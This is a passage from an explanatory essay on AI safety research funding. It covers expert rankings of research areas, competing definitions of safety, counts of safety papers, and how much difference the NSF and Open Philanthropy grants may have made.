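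| Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring agents based on language models | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 |
| Robustness to underspecification | 26 | 4.17 | 3.67 |
| Measuring uncertainty | 35 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 39 | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Defenses against jailbreaks and hidden instructions | 51 | 3.75 | 3.25 |
| Formal verification | 54 | 3.82 | 3.09 |
| Adversarial robustness to small changes | 65 | 3.25 | 3.00 |
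| Control theory | 72 | 3.09 | 2.60 |

Monitoring ranked much higher than most kinds of robustness. Underspecification, where the training data allow several different behaviors, as in CoinRun, ranked next among the areas in the table, though the experts disagreed sharply about it. Adversarial robustness to small changes, a popular academic subject, ranked near the bottom, as did control theory, one of the main backgrounds of NSF's grantees.

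These rankings are imprecise. Only four people rated the importance of measuring uncertainty. If one of them had answered 5 instead of 3, the average would have risen from 3.75 to 4.25, and the area would have moved from 35th to about 21st. The ranking also favors research that can produce results within two years. The survey focused on language models, and the areas covering robots and computer vision received too few ratings to be ranked, so the survey can't show whether most of NSF's first projects were good choices.

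### A narrow definition and a broad one

The Future of Life Institute, which funded Thomas Dietterich's work on an alarm for unfamiliar objects in 2015, now uses a much stricter test for its fellowships. Its *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) covers research on how AI could permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential, and technical research that could help make that risk extremely low. Work on preventing self-driving car collisions or making AI systems more competent in general doesn't qualify automatically, but it can if the researcher has a coherent plan for generalizing it and using it to minimize existential risk.

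Distributional shift is still part of the definition. One of the institute's examples is research that helps people judge whether a system's behavior in "a potentially different distribution of situations" could cause an existential catastrophe. By this rule, the same work on an anomaly detector could qualify or not, depending on whether the researcher had a plan for using it on dangerous AI. The seven NSF projects about accidents, at least, would need such a plan, and NSF's summaries don't give one.

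The Future of Life Institute's fellowship rule makes applicants explain a connection that NSF let them leave out. The rule can't fully prevent relabeling, because a plan is easy to write and hard to check. The institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* page calls the prevention of smaller harms valuable but outside the fellowship's scope.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues for a much broader view of AI safety. It reviews 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and sorts them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, and its two leading examples were the 2016 detection baseline by Hendrycks and Gimpel and the 2019 benchmark of damaged photographs. The second smallest group covered distributions that change over time, and the smallest included, among others, papers that directly discussed existential risk.

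Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of the engineering that keeps aircraft and nuclear plants reliable. They worry that a focus on extinction could exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about what safety research is, and make people who doubt predictions of extinction resist safety measures altogether. They don't want to abandon research on existential risk. They argue that a sharp division between near-term and long-term problems is too simple, since researchers working on either use many of the same ideas.

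The review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh is good evidence that many researchers who describe their work as making AI safer study ordinary reliability, but the search method partly produced that result. They searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a search for "robust" will find many papers on noise. They finished the search in November 2023 and left out most work published only online, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place.

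Their broad use of "AI safety" is still reasonable, like Harding and Kirk-Giannini's. But a donor who wants fewer car crashes and one who wants a lower risk of extinction could both look for projects under that name. They should choose different ones, and might pick Virginia's stress tests and Harvard's theory, respectively. A broad definition may attract more people and money, but it gives the second donor less help in deciding what to fund.

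### Funding plans in 2025 and 2026

The institute's most recent round of PhD fellowships closed in November 2025. It decided not to take applications in the fall of 2026 while it reconsiders the program, and gave no date for resuming them. The fellowship's conditions on working for AI companies had also become stricter. Fellows had to promise to give half their pay to charity if, within two years of finishing, they joined a company that was racing to build AI at least as capable as humans and was not pushing for strong regulation. The institute counts Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among these companies, and considers joining one harmful to humanity overall, even to work on a safety team.

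O'Brien and colleagues recommended that funders with less than $10 million support tests for dangerous abilities, tools for overseeing AI, and environments for studying several agents at once. They recommended larger programs for computer security. Neither list included robustness to ordinary distributional shift.

Proposals for public funding still emphasize reliability. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has urged the US government to fund research on AI reliability and security, warning of increasingly severe risks to public safety and national security. It also notes that only 32% of Americans trust AI, and argues that this will slow the adoption of useful products and economic growth. One program could serve both safety and adoption, but officials would still have to decide which projects to fund when the two conflict.

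### How many papers there are

Estimates of the amount of safety research depend heavily on the definition. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) used a map that groups papers by their citations. It included the eight groups that contained enough relevant research, which held 15,197 papers in total. Three of these groups, with 6,154 papers, were about robustness, and 4,406 of those papers were in a group almost entirely about adversarial examples. Toner and Acharya wondered whether the prestige of that topic had led researchers to neglect related ones.

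They also decided not to search for "distributional shift", because researchers use the term throughout machine learning. That was practical, but it may have left out some of the research that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had called for. It also shows how hard it is to count safety research on a subject that almost every machine learning researcher encounters.

CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) later counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. ETO explained in *Still a drop in the bucket* that it used a very broad definition and an automatic classifier that makes some mistakes. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found only 215 safety papers between 2019 and 2023, but it covered three conferences instead of the whole literature and put reliability in a separate category from safety. It probably classified much ordinary research on OOD detection as reliability.

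Even by the stricter definition, adversarial robustness was the largest area of safety research at the three conferences from 2020 to 2022. Interpretability overtook it in 2023. Of the 2,328 safety papers over the full period to 2026, 298 were about adversarial robustness, 657 about interpretability and 53 about monitoring. The experts in the 2025 survey would probably have preferred a different balance between adversarial robustness and monitoring.

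### What would have happened without the grants

Toner and Acharya found almost no papers in the robustness groups before 2014, slow growth from about 2015 and rapid growth from about 2017. The rapid growth might look like a success for the funders, but growth seems to have begun before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out in 2016 and Liang's grant began in 2017.

But the two most cited papers in these groups, from 2014 and 2015, had already shown that tiny changes to a photograph could make a network misclassify it, for example by labeling a school bus an ostrich. This discovery was so surprising that it would probably have attracted many researchers without a safety agenda. On the citation map, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is in a group about the future of AI, along with books by Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil, rather than in one of the robustness groups. This suggests that the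 agenda was more closely linked to the debate about AI risk than to the technical research on adversarial examples, though each paper on the map can belong to only one group.

More recent growth has also come mostly from researchers without a known link to the organizations and funders that specialize in AI safety. Five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences in 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 of 954, or about 16%, in 2026. These figures don't show whether early funders built a field that now attracts others, which was one of Open Philanthropy's aims, or whether the arrival of powerful language models would have attracted those researchers anyway.

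The value of Open Philanthropy's $5 million gift to NSF is uncertain for a similar reason. Suppose NSF supplied the other $15 million of the planned program. If it would otherwise have spent that money on research unrelated to safety, the gift brought $20 million into the field. If NSF would have spent it on safety research anyway, the gift added only $5 million. Open Philanthropy may also have influenced NSF's choice of subjects, such as unintended objectives, but the call doesn't show who proposed them.

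NSF could learn more by comparing the proposals that barely won with those that barely lost. If the winning teams published an average of five papers on safety under unexpected conditions over three years, and similar losing teams published four, the awards would have added about one paper per team, not five. Open Philanthropy did a rough version of this comparison in its 2017 review of the first grant round.

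A funder can also ask whether applicants have other funding before it awards a grant. The Future of Life Institute offers its fellowships partly to current PhD students "who would not otherwise have funding" for research on existential safety. Applicants have an incentive to say that they qualify, but the funder is at least asking what its money will change.

Even a careful comparison of NSF's winning and losing teams could show only how the funding affected research, not how it affected catastrophic risk. The losing teams' publications suggest what the winners might have published without the money. But nobody can observe what would have happened if companies had built the same AI systems without that research, so nobody can check whether it prevented a disaster or only led to an earlier product launch.
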